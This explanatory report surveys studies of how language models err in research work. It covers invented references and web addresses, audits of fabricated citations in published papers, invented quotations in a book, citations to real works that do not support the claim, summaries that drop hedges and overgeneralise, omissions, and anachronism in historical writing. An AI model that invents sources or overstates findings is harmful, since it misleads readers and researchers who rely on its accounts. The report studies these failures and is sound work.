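The checking model's verdicts matched those of human checkers for 97% of references in a small sample, but the 3% disagreement matters when the failure rate is only 6 or 7%. The conversations had three rounds of questions, and between 3 and 20% of the incorrect references from the first round reappeared later. A user might take the repetition as confirmation.

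*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counted invented web addresses rather than invented works. Eight models with search invented 4.8% of the addresses they gave. The rate was 10.7% for two "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches before writing a long report. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave about 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or roughly 15 per report. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two per report. The paper suggests that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but the researchers could not check this from outside. An invented address is a less serious error than an invented article, since the work it is meant to point to may exist elsewhere.

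Nearly all the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing. A reference that passes these tests may still not support the claim it is cited for.

### Two audits of published papers

Laboratory tests can't show how many invented references authors catch before publication. Two large audits of finished papers in May 2026 found very different numbers of them.

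Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that looked for fabricated references in biomedical papers. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), their automated system scanned almost 2.5 million papers with about 125.6 million references. They kept only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed, the main index of medical research, gives each article it lists. The system compared these references with several databases and used AI to separate fabrications from harmless discrepancies, such as shortened titles. It flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers.

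Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

The other audit is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They took 111 million references from three collections of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which cover mainly the mathematical and physical sciences, biology, and the social sciences respectively. The method works roughly like this:

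1. Extract the title from each reference and search for it in an index built from two scholarly databases. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. Use a model to remove references to non-academic sources and to repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%.
3. Look up the rest on Google Scholar and count any that still can't be verified as unmatched.
4. Subtract the unmatched rate from before models came into wide use. What remains is the estimate of invented references.

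The last step is necessary because even reference lists with no invented entries contain typing errors and works that no database covers. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

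| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Open-access biomedical papers | Three preprint collections and PubMed Central |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References included | 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier | 111 million, with or without one |
| What they count | Individual references flagged as fabricated | The rise in unmatched titles above the earlier level |
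| Result | 4,046 over the whole period | About 146,932 in 2025 alone |

### Why the totals differ

Wider coverage explains only a small part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central alone in August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz's team flagged in more than three years. That is about one reference in 370, compared with one in 24,000 in the *Lancet* audit.

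The PubMed identifier is probably the main reason. An article that doesn't exist has no PubMed entry, so a reference to it will usually have no identifier unless someone supplies a false one or software attaches another article's. Topaz's team left out the 23% of references without identifiers, and this group probably contains most of the wholly invented works.

The two teams also set different standards of evidence. Topaz's system had to classify each reference. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated but not how many fabrications the system missed, so the 4,046 is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total without deciding whether any particular reference is invented, so they can't give an editor a list of invented citations.

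The larger estimate would be too high if authors have begun to cite more real works that databases are slow to index, because those works would count as unmatched. It would be too low if models often alter details, since a real title with the wrong author or year normally counts as a match. An invented title can also pass if several papers have already cited it, because Google Scholar then lists it as a cited work. Zhao and colleagues regard their figure as conservative, and their checks with other methods gave similar results. The true number for these collections is probably much closer to theirs than to Topaz's.

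### Are models the cause?

Neither audit observed anyone using a model. Topaz and his colleagues say their analysis cannot determine the cause, and they mention paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI. These possible causes can overlap, since a paper mill may use a model. The team's data begin in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, so they have no earlier period for comparison.

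Zhao and colleagues have almost three years of earlier data, in which the unmatched rate was fairly stable. They also estimated model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more signs of model use had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more signs of it. That correlation leaves most of the variation between subfields unexplained, and hurried authors might both use models and check their references badly. But the sharpest rise in both audits came in mid-2024, and no other explanation fits the timing as well. Models are very likely the main cause of the increase, though they don't account for every invented reference in it.

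Most papers with invented references have reference lists that are largely sound, which makes an invented item easier to overlook. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

### Fields, authors and false credit

The social sciences and computer science have the highest rates of invented references. The social science rate, 1.91%, comes from SSRN, which also hosts work in law and the humanities, so it is the closest figure in either audit to a rate for conceptual writing. Neither audit gives a separate rate for philosophy or history.

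Authors who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers cited invented works had published 62% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers, and on SSRN 73% fewer. Invented references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team.

Invented references tend to credit researchers who are already prominent. Zhao and colleagues linked the names in invented arXiv references to real researchers where they could. Compared with the authors in real references from the same month and field, the falsely credited researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. Prominent names appear often in training text, so a model filling in the author of a plausible title would probably favour them. Typing errors would not obviously produce this pattern, which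 is another reason to suspect that models generated the references.

A famous author's name on an unfamiliar title is weak evidence that the work exists. It may even make an invented reference more convincing to a reader who knows the author's field but not all their publications.

### Invented quotations in a book about truth

Neither audit covers quotations. FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) describes a *New York Times* report that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality published in May 2026, contained invented and misattributed quotations. In a chapter on AI lies, the book credits the technology journalist Kara Swisher with a passage that begins "The most sophisticated A.I. language model is like a mirror". Swisher told the newspaper that she "never said that".

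Rosenbaum's book also attributed false quotations to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). NDTV's *Book About 'AI Truth' Exposed For Containing Fake AI-Hallucinated Quotes* reports more than half a dozen false quotations and says that Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude in writing the book. He acknowledged "a handful", according to The Daily Beast's *Author Busted Using Fake AI-Generated Quotes in Book Critiquing AI*.

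Much like an invented reference, the Swisher passage joins a real person to a subject she writes about, in words that sound reasonable for her. But failing to find a quotation proves less than failing to find a title, because people also speak in interviews and at events that nobody transcribes. A reporter could ask Swisher whether she said it. For a dead philosopher, the checker needs the book and page that the quotation supposedly comes from. If the text gives neither, that is a good reason not to rely on the quotation.

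### arXiv's penalty

arXiv announced a penalty for unchecked model output on 14 May 2026. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model wrote. Invented references count as evidence, and so do comments the model has left in the text. CERN Courier (2026) gives the example of an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, set out the policy in a note. After the ban, authors must have any new paper accepted elsewhere before arXiv will take it, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports.

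Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The audit by Zhao and colleagues, which examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected before the new policy, supports this doubt. By August 2025, the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in these manuscripts as in accepted papers, although the moderators do not check reference lists systematically. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all the invented references submitted got through moderation. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained.

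The high standard of proof protects authors who cite obscure but real works, such as articles in small journals that no database covers. It also requires somebody to investigate each suspicious reference before arXiv can act, and Zhao and colleagues estimate more than 3,000 invented references a month on arXiv alone. The ban applies to every listed author, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, so co-authors have a strong reason to read the reference list. This will help least with single-author papers, which have among the highest rates of invented references.

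## Real sources reported wrongly

A reference can have correct bibliographic details even when the text misreports what the work contains. Fan and colleagues give an example involving SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing models. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it, with the correct details. But SimpleQA was designed to use questions whose answers would stay the same over time, so the paper nearly contradicts the claim.

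An unsupported citation names a real work that doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that such errors are common because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. A model can therefore learn a paper's title well but its contents badly. Searching the web should help by letting the model read the paper, but many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models in this test could not open directly from the links they found.

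Web search made invented references much rarer in this test, as the previous section described. Its effect on unsupported citations was less consistent. Fan and colleagues counted a claim as a failure if either its reference or its content was wrong. Subtracting the reference failures from the total leaves the claims that had a sound reference but unsupported content:

| Model | Sound reference, unsupported content: without search | With search |
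|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking mode) | 47.2% of claims | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.4% | 22.6% |

These claims made up 88% of GPT-5.2's failures with search and 63% without it. Opus 4.5 improved much more with search, but the comparison may not be entirely fair. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedia pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are harder to open and summarise. Judging content is also harder than judging references. The checking model agreed with human checkers on 87.9% of content verdicts, and the two humans agreed with each other on only 92.5%.

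### Newer models with search

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models, including several from early 2026. Each model searched the web and wrote cited reports to answer research questions. Software then paired each sentence with its link and checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the specific facts. A model judged the last two checks, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts to calibrate the check for factual support.

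| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

A bad citation may look sound because a reader who clicks on the link and skims the page will usually find the right subject. The newer Claude and GPT models in the table also did worse than their predecessors.

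The last column probably overstates the number of errors. The judge failed citations it was uncertain about, as well as those where the page contradicted the claim or didn't mention it. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although the citation may have applied only to the last one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes an earlier benchmark that found much higher rates of support in 2025, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The questions and the judging differed, so the gap doesn't show that models got worse.

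The judge has particular difficulty with partial support, where a source backs only part of a claim. Suppose a text cites a survey for the claim that reading diaries helped both students and teachers, but the survey covered only students. The judge instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) would class this as partial support. They also require the judge to preserve every condition, date and qualification. Onweller and colleagues' judge could only pass or fail the whole sentence.

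Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching two models could do, from 2 tool calls (searches and similar actions) to 150. The share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed almost as reliable and relevant as before. The judge's strictness didn't change, so it can't easily explain the decline. The figures for short searches are noisy because those searches produce few citations, and long searches may lead a model to make more detailed claims, but the decline is large enough to suggest that models have trouble keeping many sources apart.

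### Findings credited to the wrong paper

A model can attribute a finding to the wrong source. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) collected examples by asking scientists to question a model about the scientists' own papers. The researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, a small, older model that they could run on their own computers. Its answers illustrate kinds of error but don't measure how often current models make them.

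In one answer about four papers, Mixtral described "a central theme in all three papers" and then used material that appeared only in the fourth. Elsewhere it attributed techniques from one paper to experiments in another, or gave the wrong year for a paper's findings. These errors can be hard to notice because each finding is real and comes from a paper on the right subject, so a reader would have to remember which paper it came from to catch the mistake.

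In a deep research system, a finding may pass through several models before reaching the final report. One condenses the web pages, another writes notes from the condensed versions, and a third (the orchestrator) assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. They checked sentences from each stage of three leading open-source systems against the material that stage had received. A sentence failed if the material didn't support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

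Stages that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the stage that summarised all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, and the note-writing stage did so in 70.8%. The small model that AI-Q uses for the notes may explain part of the difference, but the contrast suggests that merging sources is much riskier than summarising one.

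Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to its orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were problems with citations. For example, the orchestrator might combine findings from two papers and cite only one, so half of a true sentence appears unsupported. The researchers told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it original snippets from the sources instead of notes. These changes led to a 5% increase in the share of claims that their citations supported. The judge was also a model, and its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

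### How a claim outgrows its evidence

A model can also name the right paper and describe the right finding, but state the finding too broadly. A small change is enough, as the survey of reading diaries in the first section's table shows. Suppose the survey's conclusion was: "Among 60 first-year students at one college, those who kept a reading diary remembered more of a novel, possibly because the diary helped."

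| What a summary changes | Resulting sentence | What the sentence now claims |
|---|---|---|
| The tense | "Among first-year students at one college, those who keep a reading diary remember more of a novel, possibly because the diary helps." | A lasting pattern, although the survey covered one group at one time |
| The population | "People who kept a reading diary remembered more of a novel, possibly because the diary helped." | A result about readers in general, although the survey covered only students |
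| The hedge | "Among 60 first-year students at one college, those who kept a reading diary remembered more of a novel because the diary helped." | A cause, although keen readers may simply be more likely to keep diaries |

All three changes together give "Reading diaries help people remember novels." Linguists call this a generic, a sentence that describes a whole category without saying how many members it applies to. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and warn that audiences may interpret such sentences differently. Some readers may think the sentence about diaries applies to nearly everyone, while its author could defend it by saying it meant only some people.

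Models also drop qualifications when they summarize conceptual text, though the missing qualification is more often a condition than a description of the sample. Suppose a philosopher argues that promises bind when both parties are free to refuse. A model that summarizes this as "promises bind" omits the condition her argument depends on. It also attributes to her the view that promises made under threat are binding, which she may reject.

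### Peters and Chin-Yee's test of summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. Coders checked the conclusions of each text for generics, results in the present tense, and recommendations. A summary counted as overgeneralising if its conclusions had at least one of these features and the original's had none.

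One abstract reported a trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. Over 26 weeks, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omitted the doses, the trial's duration and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

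Peters and Chin-Yee also tested whether asking for accuracy would help. They compared a plain request for a summary with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts that each newer model overgeneralised.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
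| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Across all the models, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, while acknowledging that they haven't tested it, that mentioning inaccuracies might cause them, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They tried only one wording, so a more specific request, such as to keep the original's tense and population, might work better. A third prompt, which told the model to work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

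The researchers had human summaries of the 100 full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise research for other experts. These summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries. The paper and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* both describe this as about five times "more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. Human writers with more reason to exaggerate, such as university press officers, might have generalised more often than the experts.

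The coders did not judge whether broader claims were true, so a present-tense sentence counted as a generalisation even if the evidence supported it. The original abstracts also generalised, with 108 of the 200 containing generalised conclusions. The results therefore measure how far summaries depart from their sources, not how often they are false. This is the right measure for someone who asked for a summary. The coding would need changes for philosophy, where authors normally write in the present tense.

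The newer models mostly did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee's main explanation is that the people who rate answers in training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach models to leave out qualifications. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then in preview, overgeneralised less than most other new models, but one model is weak evidence. They also found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower when they set the models to choose words with the least randomness. All these models are now old, so the rates and ranking should not be applied to current ones.

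The same habit may affect papers that people write with a model's help. *SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts on machine learning and language processing from before and after models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed level. This fits with models removing hedges as they edit, but the study didn't observe anyone using a model.

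Readers may not mind the change, or even notice it. The sentence about diaries is easier to remember than the original. Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until one realises that it has changed the meaning.

### A wrong term and what follows from it

A model can misreport a whole paper by misunderstanding one term. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a scientist who asked Mixtral about "BVI noise". Mixtral expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem", but in the scientist's papers it meant "Blade Vortex Interaction", which occurs when a rotor blade meets the swirling air that another blade left behind. The answer then discussed monopole terms, which describe one type of sound source, although BVI noise involves another type, the dipole.

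The likely cause is the word-by-word process described in the first section. Boundary value problems come up throughout mathematics and physics, so the phrase was probably far more common in Mixtral's training text than the phrase about rotor blades. Once Mixtral had written the wrong phrase, it continued from that text, and the following sentences fitted the mistake. A careful reader could have noticed that "Boundary Value Problem" should shorten to BVP, but the later sentences contain no such clue.

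Another scientist asked Mixtral what a diffractive optic was. The answer was that it changes light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". These are all real optical processes, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction, the spreading and interference of light waves as they pass fine structures. The answer is coherent and uses the right vocabulary, so a reader who doesn't know the subject has little reason to doubt it. It may reflect what texts commonly say about optics in general, which would explain why it omits the process that sets these devices apart.

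### True answers to a different question

The scientist who asked about diffractive optics also asked how they are made, but Mixtral described their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, "but it's not the question that was asked." In another case, a scientist asked about the results of an experiment on an actuator (a device that produces movement) and instead received an accurate account of what its designers had hoped to achieve.

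The way these systems find passages may contribute to such answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' software selected sentences that were similar in meaning to the question. A question about making diffractive optics is similar to almost any sentence about diffractive optics, so the model may receive many sentences about the optics and few about how to make them. It then writes a fluent answer from what it has. Overshadowing, in which the model answers a more familiar question, could produce the same result even when the right passage is available.

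Checking each citation wouldn't expose these errors, because every sentence might have a source that fully supports it. Rereading the question would expose the error in the answer about manufacture, since the answer never explains how to make anything. The error in the actuator answer is harder to catch, because a sentence about reducing noise could describe a goal or a result, and a reader may need to check the paper to find out which.

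### What the answer leaves out

Mixtral also missed the main points of papers. When one scientist asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach, Mixtral's answer covered computational efficiency and complexity. The paper's central point was that the number of combinations grows exponentially as the model includes more data, which causes the other problems. An accurate list of minor limitations could lead a reader to think that a faster computer would solve the approach's problems.

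Smaller omissions can matter too. When asked how engineers had tested the microphones in an array before using it, Mixtral correctly named four measurements: sensitivity, frequency response, distortion and background noise. It left out the test conditions, such as the frequency and sound pressure used to measure sensitivity. The scientists considered this omission misleading because the results depend on those conditions.

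Omission is the hardest of these errors to see from the text alone. A reader can catch an unsupported citation or a wrongly expanded term by comparing the sentence with the source. When a summary leaves something out, the remaining sentences may all be true, and the reader can discover the gap only by knowing what the source contains. People often ask for a summary because they haven't read the source, so they are unlikely to notice what is missing.

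Omissions are hard to count because researchers need a complete list of what a review should have covered. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used an earlier review by some of the same researchers, which had identified 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They asked five tools to find these articles. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. The missing articles included one of only four specifically about the Spanish plume.

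Much of this was a problem of access. When two of the tools could use a university library's subscriptions, one found 82 articles instead of 42, and the other found 79 instead of 15. Without that access, the tools were also better at finding recent articles than older ones. A review based on their results might describe 42 articles accurately and still give a distorted history of the subject, and readers couldn't tell from the text that another 60 were missing.

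A model given every source can still misjudge which ones matter. Al Kalbani and colleagues supplied all 102 articles to tools running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, and asked them to interpret each one. All three correctly identified the 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in substance. But they also classed 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, so only about 21% to 35% of the articles they put in that category belonged there, depending on the tool. An author who relied on such a list could cite dozens of real articles for a subject they barely discuss.

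The same three tools then wrote syntheses of the articles. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which, found the syntheses largely accurate but not very insightful. These results are better for accuracy than the rates of supported facts in Onweller and colleagues' test, perhaps because the models had a fixed set of articles instead of the open web. But a synthesis could get full marks on that test by correctly reporting one minor finding from each article, without ever mentioning why anyone had studied the subject.

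## Errors in historical work

Historical sources are usually incomplete and often contradict each other, so a model can report each one accurately and still get the history wrong. Historians have to date things, read each source by the standards of its time, weigh conflicting records, and separate what the evidence shows from what it suggests. Models make typical errors in all four tasks, and training on mostly modern text probably encourages each of them.

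### What history demands beyond correct facts

Many documents carry no date, so historians have to work out when they were written. In 2025 the Matura, Poland's school-leaving exam, asked history candidates which of three quoted documents came first. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues put this question to eight models three times each (*Lost in Historical Time?*, 2026). The models recognised the documents, but four never scored and a fifth scored only once. Models often named the right people and ideas but put them in the wrong period or order. Modern histories tend to mention a treaty and its consequences together, so a model may learn that they are connected but not which came first.

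Models often treat a historical source simply as information about the world, without considering who wrote it, when, and what the author could have known. Trzoss and colleagues call this "source decontextualization". For instance, encyclopaedias from around 1910 often explained beri-beri, a nutritional deficiency, as a fungal disease. Such an entry is good evidence of what people believed at the time but poor evidence about beri-beri. Trzoss and colleagues give the example of a question about which of two chronicle fragments describes later events. Six of the eight models failed it every time. But the question told candidates to use information from both fragments, so comparing their contents isn't obviously the wrong method, and these failures may simply be more dating errors. Modern text encourages the habit because it contains far more correct explanations of beri-beri than accounts of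 what doctors used to think.

Models can also make errors when historical records conflict. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes two accounts of how Western education came to India. A colonial government commission reported in 1882 that the British official Thomas Macaulay had tipped the balance towards teaching in English. The nationalist historian Baman Das Basu replied in 1922 that Indians themselves had helped to introduce Western education, and that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's famous memorandum. A historian would consider what each author wanted to prove and check when the college opened. A model may repeat one account as settled, or present both as equally good without testing either. Modern reference works mostly give historians' conclusions without the reasoning, so models are trained on many conclusions and fewer examples of how historians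 reached them.

Suppose an inventory from 1640 lists a Latin Bible among a merchant's goods. The entry shows that he owned the book and suggests that he could read Latin, but he may have inherited the book without being able to read it. A model that writes "the merchant read Latin" leaves out that qualification, much as the summaries of medical trials in the previous section do. Textbooks and popular histories leave out many such qualifications to keep the story readable, and models learn from these books.

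### Anachronism

Anachronism is attributing to a period a word, idea or institution that it did not have. The physician who found bacteria in a well in 1640, in the first section's table, is a crude case. Underwood and colleagues give a subtler one. An 1888 medical textbook explained blood flow with the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A current model's answer to the same question was "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation." Every word in that answer existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The phrase also changes the meaning, because "the real cause" implies a single cause, while "primary driver" leaves room for others. A historian of medicine who relied on the paraphrase could attribute to the textbook a view of causation that isn't in it.

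The same researchers found direct evidence that modern training text biases models this way. They collected questions whose correct answers came from texts published between 1831 and 1930, added wrong or modern-sounding alternatives, and measured which answer each model gave the highest probability. On fill-in-the-gap questions, Qwen 2.5 72B, which was trained mostly on recent text, ranked the authentic answer first only 10.8% of the time, a rate that random guessing can beat. Talkie-1930, a much smaller model trained only on text from before 1930, did so 39.5% of the time.

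### Can models write about 1914 without it?

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested three ways of getting a model to write like an author from the years 1905 to 1914. The first was prompting. They told GPT-4o when a passage was published and asked it to continue in the same style, sometimes after showing it 20 examples. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of period texts. The third was to use GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914.

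Because people are poor at dating short passages, the researchers trained another model to estimate when a text was written. It placed most of GPT-4o's continuations in the twenty-first century. They compared its estimates for each model's text with those for real period passages, using a measure that is 0 when two sets of dates have the same spread. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914 scored 0.006, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002.

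One passage, from a 1913 book, ended by introducing the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o continued with an anachronistic passage about how a flash might disturb "the ambiance of a scene" in wildlife and candid photography. GPT-1914 avoided anachronism by writing about gelatine plates and paper coated with collodion, but its advice that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least" makes no sense.

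A text can sound old and still contain modern ideas, so the researchers also used human judges. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beri-beri, Alsace (then part of Germany) and sunrise on the moon, which a writer in 1913 imagined as full of colour. Models answered questions based on these passages, and three experts judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. The experts often had to do extra research, and they struggled to judge attitudes, such as how ethnocentric a writer of the time would have been. They agreed on 79.4% of answers, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

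In a second test, a new group of experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question and tried to pick the real one.

| Who wrote the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80.0% | 30% |
| An author from 1905–1914 | Not tested | 56% |

If the experts had been unable to tell the answers apart, they would have picked each about 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model's answers fooled them fairly often, but they preferred the real passages by a wide margin. The plausibility figures for the other two models may be too high, because the experts didn't mark down answers with disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which appeared in up to 20% of answers, depending on the model. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliably simulating the past may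 require training a model on period text from the start.

### Better period style, but still pastiche

The 2026 study gives a more favourable picture of recent models. Most of its tasks also involved writing or completing text. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts, and each question specifies a context, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. For tasks that required writing a passage or a line of dialogue, the researchers set a 100-point scale on which authentic passages average 90. GPT-4o scored 26.0, GPT-4.1 44.0, GPT-5.6 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, 71.4. On questions of knowledge and inference, where full marks are possible, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1.

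The team, which includes scholars of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, credits recent models with "a remarkable grasp of period style". When they asked GPT-6 Astra for text from 1884, date-estimation software usually placed the result within four years of 1884. Models also use context. GPT-5.4's score on writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers paired the questions with the wrong contexts, so a user who asks for "a Victorian view" without saying whose is likely to get a worse answer.

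GPT-4o's errors made its text sound modern, while the remaining errors often exaggerate how different the past was. The models make characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where real ones wouldn't, and make women unusually pious. Readers who know the period mainly from costume dramas may find this more convincing than authentic text. The models could often detect the problem. When the researchers showed reasoning models their own weak answers beside authentic ones, the models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time.

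Talkie-1930 scored only 32.9 on the writing tasks, even after it was trained to follow instructions. Underwood and colleagues now suspect that the first convincing historical chatbots will come from models that have information about the present and take into account how it differs from the past, a considerable change from their 2025 conclusion. The test has limits. Its sources are published English texts, which over-represent educated writers. The main scores come from Claude models used as judges, so the researchers left Claude out of the comparison. On 90 difficult pairs of answers, the judge agreed with human readers 68.9% of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with each other (66.7%).

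### The Chinese imperial examinations

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more of historical work than writing in the style of a period. It uses ProHist-Bench, a set of 400 questions about the examinations that selected officials in imperial China for over 1,300 years. Six historians wrote the questions and reference answers from 125 sources, and at least one other historian reviewed each question. Ninety questions cover terms, 150 cover facts and 120 require historical reasoning. The other 40 require the model to write an examination essay as if it were a candidate of the time.

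The historians also wrote 10,891 scoring criteria, about 27 per question. Each is worth between 1 and 5 points, and a model acting as judge decides whether the answer meets it. The judge then subtracts penalties:

| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Inventing a reference or historical source | 5 points |
| Misunderstanding a core term | 5 points |
| Forcing a social-science theory or poor analogy onto the subject | 3 points |
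| Quoting a classical text without a citation | 3 points |
| Converting a Chinese reign year to the wrong Western year | 3 points |
| Writing too casually | 1 point |

If the criteria for a question add up to 40 points, an answer that meets criteria worth 15 but cites an invented source would lose 5 and score 10 out of 40, or 25%. The essays have much harsher penalties. Using a character from an emperor's name in an essay could disqualify a real candidate, and the model loses 60 points for it.

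On the first three kinds of question, Qwen3-235B scored 28.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7% or 29.3%, since the paper reports both figures. GPT-5.2 in thinking mode scored 14.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.0% and Llama 4 Scout scored 2.7%. The essays went much better, with a top score of 87.1% for Qwen3-Max. The share of criteria that three of the 18 models met shows where they were weak:

| Ability | What the criteria reward | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 (thinking) |
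|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept definition | Defining a term concisely | 47% | 48% | 32% |
| Fact organisation | Explaining how an event or institution developed | 26% | 25% | 13% |
| Historical comparison | Identifying differences between dynasties | 34% | 24% | 10% |
| Evidentiary reasoning | Supporting conclusions with historical evidence | 27% | 38% | 21% |
| Comprehensive evaluation | Assessing overall significance | 49% | 46% | 26% |
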